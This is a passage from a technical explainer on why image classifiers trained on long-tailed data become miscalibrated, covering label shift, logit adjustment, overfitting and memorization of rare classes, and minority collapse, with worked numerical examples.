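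The experiment makes it less likely that small training sets are the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributes. The figures are averages over several sizes, not comparisons between individual pairs of equal size, and the test mix still differs from the heavy-tailed training mix. The gap also isn't interchangeable with ECE, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a few confident mistakes can increase the gap a great deal. The CIFAR-100 result is an extreme case, because a network that recognized only the three common classes, even perfectly, would have an accuracy of 3%.

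### Newer pretrained models

The benchmark figures date from 2021 to 2023 and describe networks trained on the long-tailed images without the large-scale pretraining that is now common. They may not apply to newer classifiers, many of which start from a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP is trained on images and their captions, and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. Prompt tuning adapts such a model by learning a better text input for the class names, often without changing the rest of the network.

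ECE figures for models prompt-tuned on long-tailed data are hard to find. Two papers from 2026 instead use standard benchmarks and distinguish between base classes, which have examples in the tuning data, and novel classes, which have none. In *M-PFT* (2026), the average ECE on base classes over nine tuning methods was 4.5% for CLIP and 2.8% for SigLIP, a similar model. On novel classes, CLIP's ECE rose from 4.4% before tuning to 12.6% after tuning with a method called CoOp. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 12.5% for CoOp on novel classes and describes the error as severe overconfidence.

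A novel class has no tuning examples, so it resembles the far end of a long tail. The CoOp results show that tuning on some classes can make a pretrained model overconfident on others. But they don't show what happens to a class with five examples when another has 500, and the ECE of 38.1% from CIFAR-100-LT can't be used to estimate the calibration error of a pretrained model tuned on such data.

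## Can a change in the class mix alone make a classifier overconfident?

Yes, a classifier that has learned the exact probabilities for its training data can still be badly overconfident on data with a different class mix. Some of the ECE on long-tailed benchmarks, which use balanced test sets, may therefore come from the change in class mix rather than from faulty training.

### A perfect classifier on a balanced test set

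Suppose a head class supplies 90% of the training images and a tail class 10%. Every image shows pattern A, B or C, and nothing else in it helps to tell the classes apart. The patterns appear with these chances:

| Pattern | Chance in a head image | Chance in a tail image | Head and tail images per 1,000 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 720 and 20 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.40 | 171 and 40 |
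| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 9 and 40 |

Of the 740 training images with pattern A, 720 belong to the head class, so the probability of the head class is 97.3%. For pattern B it is 171/211, or 81.0%. For pattern C the tail class is more likely, at 40/49, or 81.6%. A classifier that gives these probabilities has an ECE of zero on the training mix, and no classifier can be more accurate there.

Now take 1,000 new images, 500 from each class, with the patterns as common within each class as before:

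| Pattern | Prediction and confidence | Head and tail images per 1,000 in the balanced mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | head, 97.3% | 400 and 100 | 80.0% |
| B | head, 81.0% | 95 and 200 | 32.2% |
| C | tail, 81.6% | 5 and 200 | 97.6% |

The classifier's outputs are the same as before, but pattern B now comes from the tail class about two times in three. With ten bins, pattern A falls into the top bin, where the gap is 17.3 points. Patterns B and C share the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the mean confidence is 81.3% and the accuracy is 59.0%, a gap of 22.3 points. Each of these two bins holds half of the images, so the ECE is 8.65 + 11.14 = 19.79 points, or 19.8%.

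Even this figure is too low. The classifier is overconfident by 49 points on pattern B and underconfident by 16 points on pattern C, and the errors partly cancel because the two patterns share a bin. With a bin for each pattern, the ECE would be 26.3%. (Grouped by true class instead, the overconfidence falls entirely on the tail images.)

The direction of the error depends on the new mix. The same classifier, tested on mixes with different shares of the head class, gives these averages:

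| Share of head class | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.0% | 98.4% | −4.5 |
| 90% (as in training) | 93.1% | 93.1% | 0 |
| 70% | 91.2% | 81.3% | +9.9 |
| 50% | 89.3% | 69.5% | +19.8 |
| 10% | 85.5% | 45.9% | +39.6 |

As tail images become more common, accuracy drops steeply but confidence falls slowly, so the classifier becomes overconfident. If the head class becomes more dominant than it was in training, the classifier is underconfident.

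### Bayes' rule and the correction

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class *y* for an image *x*:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

The likelihood $P(x\mid y)$ is how often images of class *y* look like *x*, and $P(y)$ is the share of images in that class. The denominator is the same for every class, so a class's probability is proportional to its likelihood times its share. For pattern B in training, the products are 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.171 for the head class and 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.040 for the tail class. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 81.0% and 19.0%.

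Suppose the shares change but the likelihoods don't. Writing Bayes' rule once for each mix and dividing one equation by the other cancels the likelihood:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{new}}(x)}.$$

The last fraction doesn't depend on the class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With $w_y$ for the new share divided by the old, the result is

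$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{w_y\,P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_{\text{train}}(j\mid x)}.$$

When the example moves to a balanced mix, the head class has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the tail class a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. For pattern B, the weighted probabilities are 0.45 for the head class and 0.95 for the tail class, which rescale to 32.2% and 67.8%. The 32.2% is exactly the share of head images in the balanced table.

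The correction is much older than the long-tailed benchmarks. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class version and stressed that it concerns true probabilities, whatever method estimates them. A year later, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it for any number of classes and already called it "well-known". They had case-control studies in mind, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on such a sample learns that half of all people are sick, and its probabilities need correcting before anyone applies it to the general population. (The same formula can undo the effect of undersampling, which also changes the training mix.)

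Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, showed the effect for the opposite change, from a balanced mix to an unequal one. They drew points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, one per class, and computed the exact class probabilities for equal shares. Then they made one class four times as common as the other. If the classifier had still been calibrated, about half of the points to which it gave a 40% to 60% probability of being in the more common class would have belonged to that class. Most did, and the formula implies a share between 73% and 86%.

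### Logit adjustment

In softmax, multiplying a probability by a weight is the same as adding the logarithm of the weight to the logit. The corrected logit of class *y* is therefore

$$z_y+\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}.$$

On a balanced test set every new share is equal, so subtracting $\log P_{\text{train}}(y)$ is enough. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues brought this correction into the study of long-tailed neural networks in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020), while noting that the idea was not new. They aimed for a low balanced error, which is the error rate averaged over classes with equal weight. The prediction that minimizes it is the class under which the image is most likely, regardless of the class shares.

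After logit adjustment, the classifier in the example predicts head with 80.0% confidence for pattern A, tail with 67.8% for pattern B and tail with 97.6% for pattern C. These confidences match the accuracies on the balanced mix, so the ECE is zero. Accuracy rises from 69.5% to 80.0% because the classifier now assigns pattern B to the class that produces it more often.

With two classes, moving the decision threshold could also produce the new predictions, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out. Here the classifier would predict the tail class whenever its original probability exceeds 10%, the tail's share of the training data. But a new threshold changes only the decisions, so pattern B would be labeled "tail" while its tail probability stayed at 19.0%, although 67.8% of such images in the balanced mix are tail images.

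The adjustment is correct only for the mix it was made for, so adjusting a classifier to be calibrated on a balanced benchmark can make it worse on the natural mix. On the 90:10 mix, the adjusted classifier has an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 93.1% for the original, and an ECE of 23.9%. It is underconfident by 17 points on pattern A and overconfident by 49 points on pattern B. These errors nearly cancel, so its average confidence of 78.3% is close to its accuracy.

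Menon and colleagues also built the adjustment into training. Their loss adds $\log P_{\text{train}}(y)$ to each logit before computing cross-entropy, so the network learns logits that represent the balanced probabilities. The network uses these logits unchanged at test time, and Menon and colleagues warn against adjusting them again. In the example, a second adjustment would change the prediction for pattern A from head at 80% to tail at 69%. The classifier would then predict the tail class for every image, with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

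Adjustment after training multiplies the logarithm of each class's training frequency by a tunable factor $\tau$. The derivation gives $\tau=1$, and if the network's probabilities were exact, no other value could give a lower balanced error. On CIFAR-10-LT, the error fell from 27.2% without adjustment to 22.6% with $\tau=1$, but it fell further to 19.1% with the best value of $\tau$, so the probabilities were evidently not exact.

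Tuning $\tau$ for accuracy can harm calibration. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues show that changing $\tau$ amounts to changing the assumed class mix. If the training mix is 90:10 and the original probabilities are exact, then $\tau=0.5$ gives the right probabilities for a 75:25 mix, $\tau=1$ for a balanced mix, and $\tau=2$ for a 10:90 mix.

### What the classifier has to get right

The correction restores calibration even if the original probabilities aren't exact, as long as they are multiclass calibrated on the training mix. A classifier's output depends only on the image, so if the images within each class keep the same distribution, the outputs do too, and Bayes' rule also applies to the outputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the corresponding result for bins of outputs, where the class frequencies in each bin follow the same formula.

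Adjusting a classifier's probabilities for a new class mix can leave it miscalibrated even if its ECE was zero, because the adjustment uses the probability of every class and ECE checks only the largest. The earlier classifier of sparrows, finches and warblers had an ECE of zero, but its warbler predictions were overconfident. If it were adjusted to equal numbers of the three species, its warbler predictions would have a confidence of 93.8% and an accuracy of 71.4%, and its sparrow predictions would have a confidence of 51.7% and an accuracy of 62.5%. Its ECE would rise to 16.2%.

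Errors in small probabilities matter most. In the three-pattern example, suppose a network assigns pattern A to the head class with 99.7% confidence when the correct probability on the training mix is 97.3%, an error of only 2.4 points. After adjustment, it gives 97.4% instead of 80.0%, an error of 17.4 points. The network's probability for the tail class was too low by a factor of nine, and multiplying it by a large weight doesn't correct that.

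Podkopaev and Ramdas give a limit on this growth for probabilities estimated from bins. They add up the absolute errors of all classes in a bin. If the class weights are known, the total after the correction is at most $2\kappa$ times the total before it, where $\kappa$ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. When the training data is long-tailed and the test set is balanced, $\kappa$ is the imbalance factor, so a factor of 100 gives a limit of 200 times the original error. Since the total cannot exceed 2, this limit is uninformative once the original error reaches 0.01. Actual errors may grow much less, but the theory guarantees little on strongly imbalanced data.

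The shares used in the correction can be wrong too. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a trained network may not have learned the class shares of its training data exactly. It instead divides by the average probability the network gives each class, which equals the class's training share if the network is calibrated on the training mix. This change raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve published combinations of method and dataset on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018.

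### An unknown new mix

A benchmark's test mix is known, but a hospital may not know how common a disease is among next month's patients. Saerens and colleagues estimate the new shares from unlabelled data in three steps:

1. Start with the training shares and apply the classifier to the new examples.
2. Average the probabilities of each class over these examples, and take the averages as the new shares.
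3. Correct the original probabilities with the new shares, and repeat from step 2 until the shares stop changing.

In the balanced version of the three-pattern example, the estimated share of the tail class would rise from 10% to 23.7%, 34.2% and 40.7%, and eventually reach 50%. Estimating the share this way requires many images but no labels.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. The method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true shares would have given.

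The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities used to compute it. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that the method requires calibrated probabilities, which modern networks don't produce. They found that it competes very strongly with newer methods if the network is first recalibrated in a suitable way.

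### When label shift fails

All of this assumes label shift, in which only the class mix changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider the assumption reasonable where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but its symptoms may be much the same as before.

Saerens and colleagues' condition is that people collecting the data may choose training examples by class, but not by appearance within a class. CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT meet this condition if the images removed from each class are chosen at random. Nature photographs can easily violate it. A rare bird might appear mostly in summer plumage in the training set, because birdwatchers visit its habitat in summer, and mostly in winter plumage in the test set.

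The correction can't account for such a change. Suppose the probabilities of patterns A, B and C among tail images change from 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 in training to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 in the new data. On a balanced mix, the adjusted classifier still gives images with pattern A an 80% probability of belonging to the head class, but only 66.7% of them now do. The ECE is 8.2%, even though the classifier's probabilities were exact in training and the correction used the right class shares.

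*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that the assumption often fails in practice because tail classes have so little data and their test images vary widely. But this confuses having too little data with a change in the distribution. Five images can be a fair random sample of a species and still give a poor idea of what it looks like. The distribution within the class hasn't changed then, and the formula is still correct, but the network's probabilities are wrong, and more training images of the species could improve them. If the distribution itself has changed, more images from the old source won't help.

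### Chen and Su's assumption

Chen and Su, whose experiments showed ECE growing with the imbalance factor, start from a different assumption. They let the distribution of images change between the long-tailed and the balanced data, but keep the probability of each class given the image fixed. Researchers call this covariate shift. In symbols, with $p$ for the training data and $q$ for the test data:

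| Assumption | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | $p(y)\neq q(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y)$ |
| Covariate shift | $p(x)\neq q(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)$ |

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, note that under covariate shift, a model that had learned the true relationship between inputs and labels would be calibrated on both datasets. All the overconfidence on a balanced test set would then come from imperfect learning, and logit adjustment would make a perfect classifier miscalibrated. Under label shift, a classifier that is exact for the training mix needs the adjustment.

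Under covariate shift, pattern C in the three-pattern example would still come from the tail class 81.6% of the time, and A and B would still come mostly from the head class. A test set could then have equal numbers of each class only if pattern C appeared far more often. If A and B kept their relative frequencies, C would have to make up 58% of the images, compared with 4.9% in training, and it would appear on 21% of head images instead of 1%. Benchmark designers don't change how often patterns appear within a class like this when they remove images from the smaller classes, so label shift describes CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT much better.

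The two assumptions can both hold if every image leaves no doubt about its class, because the true probabilities are then 0 or 1 under any class mix. Many benchmark photographs are close to this for a human viewer. Even then, the mix can affect a network's calibration, which depends on how often each class occurs among images with the same output. A network with 39% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT cannot reliably identify the class, so images from different classes can share an output, and the frequency of each class among them can change with the mix.

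Pampari and Ermon found a similar effect under covariate shift. They recalibrated an imperfect classifier on its original data, so that 70–80% of the points it gave a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. On the shifted data, nearly all such points were positive, although the shift had not changed the true probability at any point.

The assumptions also lead to different ways of recalibrating. Both reuse labelled validation images and give more weight to those that are more common in the test data than in the validation data. The weight of an image is $q(x)/p(x)$ under covariate shift, which depends on its appearance, and $q(y)/p(y)$ under label shift, which depends only on its class. At an imbalance factor of 100, the label-shift weight of an image from the smallest class would be 100 times that of an image from the largest.

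In practice, Chen and Su use a third scheme, which gives every image from a head class a weight of 1. For a tail class, they use similar head classes to estimate what its distribution would look like with plenty of data, then weight each image by the ratio of the estimated density to the density found in training. They keep these weights between 0.3 and 5, and most are close to 1, so the procedure hardly offsets the difference in class sizes.

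Their treatment of head classes also conflicts with their starting assumption. They assume the distribution within each head class is the same in both datasets. But if two head classes of unequal size become equally common, Bayes' rule changes their probabilities for any image that could belong to either. The method may still improve calibration by giving more weight to unusual tail images, but that wouldn't confirm the assumption.

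*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, is more careful and treats the two kinds of shift as separate hypotheses. If a correction for one of them fails, that doesn't prove another kind of shift is present, because the weights may have been poorly estimated.

On CIFAR-100-LT, the class mix of the test set is known and label shift is a reasonable assumption, so logit adjustment should restore calibration if the network's probabilities are right for the training mix. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues found that networks trained with the adjustment were still poorly calibrated, which suggests errors in what the networks learn from long-tailed data.

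## Why does overfitting hit rare classes hardest?

A network overfits when it fits its training examples better than new examples from the same source. A rare class has few training examples, so the network can fit them using details that new examples of the class don't share. Training with cross-entropy keeps raising the network's confidence on the training examples, even when it does badly on new ones. Overfitting can therefore make a classifier overconfident even if the training and test data have the same class mix.

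### Cross-entropy on separated data

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, and on one example the true class's logit is 2 higher than the other's. The true class then has a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.127. Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles the difference to 4, which raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018 without changing any predictions. Larger weights lower the loss on every other training example too, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, and no finite weights minimize it. On a test image that the network gets wrong by a logit difference of 1, the same doubling raises confidence in the wrong class from 73% to 88%.

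Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how fast this happens for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights after *t* steps of gradient descent are

$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t+\mathbf{r}(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in a fixed direction and, for almost all datasets, the remainder $\mathbf{r}(t)$ stays bounded. The fixed direction is that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Growth is slow, since the main term only doubles between step 100 and step 10,000, but it never stops. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in the same way: the weights mostly get larger while their direction slowly turns.

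Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Passes through the data | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

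A training loss of 0.00003 means the network typically gave the true class a probability of 99.997%. On the validation images, the network made fewer mistakes as training went on, but its loss more than doubled because its remaining wrong predictions became far more confident. If all the validation loss came from mistakes, the network typically gave the true class of a misclassified image a probability of 1.5% after 50 passes and about two in a million after 4,000.

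The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under further conditions, a single layer of a deep network. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the two-class result to larger step sizes. Weight decay and label smoothing each stop the growth at a finite size, so most practical networks don't follow the formula to its limit, but they can still become extremely confident on their training data.

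None of this depends on class sizes. Making ten copies of every head-class image wouldn't change the max-margin direction, because only the examples nearest the boundary determine it. Menon and colleagues note that giving tail classes more weight in the loss also has little effect on separable data, because a solution with zero loss remains optimal under any weighting. Something else must therefore explain the difference between rare and common classes.

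### Larger weights for common classes

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the last layer, which computes the logit of class *i* as $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the image's features and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the weights of the class. Cross-entropy approaches its minimum as the logit of the true class goes to infinity. Head classes have many more training examples, so in this account the network lowers this loss by making their weight vectors longer, which pushes the predicted probabilities close to 1.

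Zhong and colleagues don't prove this explanation. The optimal length is infinite for every class, and they don't derive how much longer the vectors of head classes should become. The probabilities they plot as support come from a network whose class weights had already been rescaled using class-balanced sampling, so the plot doesn't test the original lengths.

A calculation in *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support. It assumes that, at the start of training, all classes have equal probabilities and all features have the same positive value. The first update to a class's weights is then proportional to its number of training images minus the average number per class. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, the average is 108, so the largest class gets an update proportional to +392 and the smallest gets one proportional to −103.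 But this describes only the first step, and the updates change as soon as the probabilities do.

Later in training, the pattern depends on the optimizer. Menon and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, head classes had longer weight vectors than tail classes. With Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight, vector length was either unrelated to class size or greater for tail classes. Balanced error was similar with both optimizers. *Long-Tailed Recognition on Binary Networks by Calibrating A Pre-trained Model* (2024) also reports long weight vectors for tail classes under Adam, and suggests that Adam takes larger steps for weights that rarely receive a strong signal.

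The cosine classifiers of Sanchez Aimar and colleagues don't use the length of each class's weight vector, but they are still severely miscalibrated, with an ECE of 32.0% on CIFAR-100-LT. Unequal lengths may add to overconfidence in networks that have them, but they can't be its only cause.

### A theory with two classes

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains the difference without relying on unequal weight vectors. It assumes two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, centred at $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the minority and $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the majority. It uses the max-margin classifier with a weight vector of length 1. The number of training examples *n* is comparable to *d*, as often happens when a network's last layer receives hundreds of features.

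Multiply each logit by +1 for the minority and −1 for the majority, so that a positive score means a correct prediction. For a new example of class $y=\pm1$, the score is approximately

$$s=\rho\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert+y\beta_0+G,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one, $\beta_0$ shifts the boundary, and $G$ is standard Gaussian noise. Training examples have the same distribution, except that every score below the margin $\kappa$ is replaced by $\kappa$:

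$$s_{\text{train}}=\max\{\kappa,\,s\}.$$

If the margin is 0.94, for instance, training examples score 0.94 even if they would have scored 0.3 or −0.5 had the classifier not trained on them. The training error is zero, but new examples don't get this increase in score and can fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

The lift comes from noise. The two clouds differ along a single direction, and the other dimensions don't help tell new examples apart. But with thousands of dimensions, the classifier can turn slightly away from the true direction and fit chance differences between the training examples. The available lift is limited. Its square, averaged over all training examples, equals $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$, which Lyu and colleagues call a shared overfitting budget.

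The minority needs more lift per example because the boundary lies closer to it. Moving the boundary towards the minority means each majority example needs less lift and each minority example needs more. Since the majority has more examples, the move helps overall until the total lift is the same in both classes. If the minority makes up 15% of the data, its examples then need 85/15, or about 5.7, times as much lift on average as majority examples.

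Lyu and colleagues simulated this case with 10,000 training examples, 4,000 dimensions and clouds centred 1.75 from the origin. Their plot shows more than half of the minority's training examples lifted to the margin. Solving their equations for this case gives:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 1,500 | about 8,500 |
| Share lifted to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Average lift per example | 0.55 | 0.10 |
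| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 25.1% | 3.1% |
| Test error of an ideal classifier | 10.5% | 1.2% |

Even the ideal classifier, which uses the true direction and the best boundary for the 85:15 mix, makes more mistakes on the minority because of the class mix alone. Overfitting adds nearly 15 percentage points to the minority's error rate and only 2 to the majority's. Both error rates grow by a similar factor, roughly 2.4 to 2.5, but calibration compares confidence with accuracy in percentage points, so the minority's larger drop in accuracy matters more.

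Training scores rise to a fixed margin only if the training data are separable. With more examples per dimension, a linear classifier can't fit them all, and the difference between training and test scores becomes smaller and smoother. It disappears as *n* becomes much larger than *d*.

### Tests on cells, photographs and reviews

Lyu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three real datasets. For the photographs and reviews, they took features from a pretrained network and trained only the final linear classifier:

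| Data | Classes | Features | Training examples | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in single cells | two types of T cell | 2,000 | 953 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | dogs and deer | 512 | 555 | 10% |
| IMDb film reviews | positive and negative | 768 | 6,377 | 2% |

In all three, the training logits fit Gaussian curves that were cut off at a margin, and test accuracy was lower for the minority. The theory evidently applies to data that aren't exactly Gaussian. But the experiments are a limited test of long-tailed training, because the network that produced the photographs' features was trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 training set, which includes 5,000 images each of dogs and deer. A network trained on long-tailed images must also learn its features from them, and Lyu and colleagues leave this for future work.

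Their theorems cover only two classes. With three classes, a simulation and a test on CIFAR-10 features showed similar cut-offs in the training logits, and they conjecture that the pattern holds for any number of classes. They also have only a conjecture for clouds wider in some directions than in others. The theory therefore explains a mechanism but can't predict how much of the ECE on a benchmark with 100 or 1,000 classes comes from overfitting.

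*Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation* (Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker, 2021) studied networks that learn their own features. The networks were trained to mark tumours, stroke lesions and small organs in medical scans by classifying every point. In the brain tumour data, background points outnumbered tumour points by about 700 to 1 on average. The networks gave background points similar logits in training and test scans, but the logits for tumour points moved towards the decision boundary in test scans and sometimes crossed it, so the networks missed parts of tumours.

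The shift grew when Li and colleagues used less training data, and in the kidney scans it was largest for the rarest class. Drawing training patches from each class equally often did not prevent it. The researchers suggest that a network can fit a few tumours with filters specific to those cases, but to fit the varied background it has to learn filters that also work on new scans. The experiments show the shift clearly, but this explanation is still a hypothesis.

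### From overfitting to overconfidence

Lower accuracy on a rare class leads to overconfidence only if confidence doesn't fall with it. In the simulation with a 15% minority, suppose training with cross-entropy keeps lengthening the weight vector. The decision boundary doesn't move, but confidence approaches 100% on nearly every example, old or new. Overconfidence then approaches the error rate, which is 25% on minority examples and 3% on majority examples when they are grouped by true class. On new data with the same 85:15 mix, the ECE approaches 6.4%, compared with zero for the ideal classifier. Label shift can't explain this gap, because the class mix hasn't changed.

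Lyu and colleagues mention the growing weights as a simple explanation for overconfident networks, but in their own study of calibration they fixed the length of the weights at 1. They also moved the boundary to give both classes the same error rate, which would be about 10% in the example. They then compared the probability assigned to the minority class with how often that class occurred. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 500 dimensions, the predicted probabilities became more inflated as the minority shrank. Reliability diagrams for the film reviews showed the same trend.

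They prove that the mean squared error of the probabilities falls as the minority share grows towards one half. Mean squared error is the two-class version of the Brier score, so a higher value doesn't prove that calibration is worse. Only their simulations show the same trend for calibration error itself, which they measure as the average squared gap between probability and frequency. Numerical checks of their formulas also indicate that, when the minority share is at most about 25%, calibration error falls with more training examples per dimension and with better separated classes.

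Overfitting causes only part of the inflation in these simulations. Moving the boundary adapts the classifier to a balanced class mix, but the calibration formulas still assume the original, imbalanced one. In the example with a 15% minority, a new case exactly on the moved boundary gets a minority probability of 50%, which is right for a balanced mix, but in the original mix only 15% of such cases belong to the minority. Even a classifier that had learned the true direction perfectly would make this error.

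On a balanced mix, this classifier is underconfident. At a logit of 1, it gives a minority probability of 73%, but the correct value is 93%. To be calibrated, it would need a weight vector with a length of about 2.5. At a length of 10, it would give the same case 99.995% instead of 93%. Overfitting therefore produces overconfidence in this model only if training makes the weights too large, as cross-entropy tends to do on separable data. The simulations keep the length at 1, which removes this effect, so they can't show how much overfitting contributes to miscalibration in ordinary networks.

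### Memorized examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) informally defines a training example as memorized if the network predicts its label after training on it but probably wouldn't if that one example had been left out. High confidence on a memorized example is weak evidence of how well the network will do on new examples, because it would probably have got this one wrong without training on it.

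The same paper argues that classifiers have to memorize to be accurate when data contain many rare and atypical cases, because a single training example may be the only guide to similar cases in the test set. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated memorization by training networks on many random subsets of the data and comparing those trained with and without each example. Memorized examples significantly improved test accuracy on several standard benchmarks, so preventing memorization altogether could reduce accuracy on rare cases.

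*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) states the hypothesis for examples with the same label, where most are typical and a few unusual ones make up the "long tail". Even a head class can have such a tail, such as dogs photographed from behind, so the term doesn't mean a set of tail classes here. In a class with only five training images, each image is a fifth of the class's training data, so leaving one out is more likely to change the network's prediction for that image. That makes memorization of tail classes plausible, but these studies don't measure it by class size.

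*Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) examines which features a network uses for each class. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the logits of the rarest classes depended on a few features with high values, sometimes only two or three, while common classes drew on many features with smaller values. If a new image of a rare class lacks one of those few features, the logit for that class can drop sharply. This is consistent with the idea that the network learns filters specific to its training images, although a small set of features could also be enough to reliably recognize a class with a distinctive appearance.

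Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops between training and test images on Places-LT, a long-tailed collection of scene photographs. They trained the network with logit adjustment slightly stronger than the theoretical value. Recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, was 84.2% for head classes and 82.7% for tail classes on the training images, so the network had fitted both groups almost equally well. On test images, recall fell to 35.5% for head classes and 20.4% for tail classes, which is 42% and 25% of the training values.

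### When rare classes are underfitted

Memorization can't explain every failure on tail classes, because some networks don't fit their training images. Zhu and colleagues trained with plain cross-entropy on ImageNet-LT and found that recall on tail classes was about half as high on test images as on training images, but training error was also higher for tail classes.

The problem was much greater on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100. Zhu and colleagues averaged the probability of each class over all the training images. For a perfectly fitted training set, this average equals the class's share of the images. For tail classes, it was 72% lower. The network therefore assigned tail-class training images an average probability of at most 28% for their true class, so it had not confidently memorized them. The corresponding shortfalls were 20% on CIFAR-10-LT and 13% on ImageNet-LT. Zhu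 and colleagues used a small 32-layer network for the CIFAR data and altered the images at random during training, both of which make memorization harder.

Another line of theory predicts that rare classes can become impossible to tell apart. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) models a network's final features as variables that can be optimized freely, and considers data with only two class sizes. Above a certain imbalance, the weight vectors of all the small classes merge into one, so the network gives these classes equal probabilities for every image. If 30 tail classes merged, none could have a probability above 1/30, so the network would never predict a tail class with high confidence. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) cites this effect, called minority collapse, as an established result and notes that later work found the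 exact threshold.

Whether collapse occurs depends on weight decay. According to *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), the original experiments produced collapse at an imbalance of about 100 only when weight decay was around 0.005. At 0.0005, the value Zhu and colleagues used for CIFAR-100-LT, collapse required an imbalance of more than 1,000. With no weight decay, under the theory, collapse cannot occur at any finite imbalance, and training separates all the classes, as Soudry and colleagues' analysis assumes. The two theories describe different amounts of regularization. Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100-LT suggest that a network can badly underfit its tail classes well before they collapse.

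A network can mislabel test images of a tail class because it memorized the training images and fails to recognize new ones, or because it underfitted them and never learned to recognize the class. More training can reduce underfitting, but a network that fits every training example can still make test errors, as the large network in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) did.

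## Are the rare or the common classes overconfident?

Published papers disagree about which classes are more overconfident. Chen and Su write that networks trained on long-tailed data are more overconfident on head classes. Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021) agree in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, and Zhong and colleagues report the same for both head and medium classes. But Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, found more overconfidence on rare classes. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for drawing reliability diagrams, also shows the minority class moving towards overconfidence as imbalance grows.

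Much of the disagreement comes from how each paper groups its predictions. Grouping by true class instead of predicted class can reverse the direction of the error, as it did for the warblers.

### One classifier, two answers

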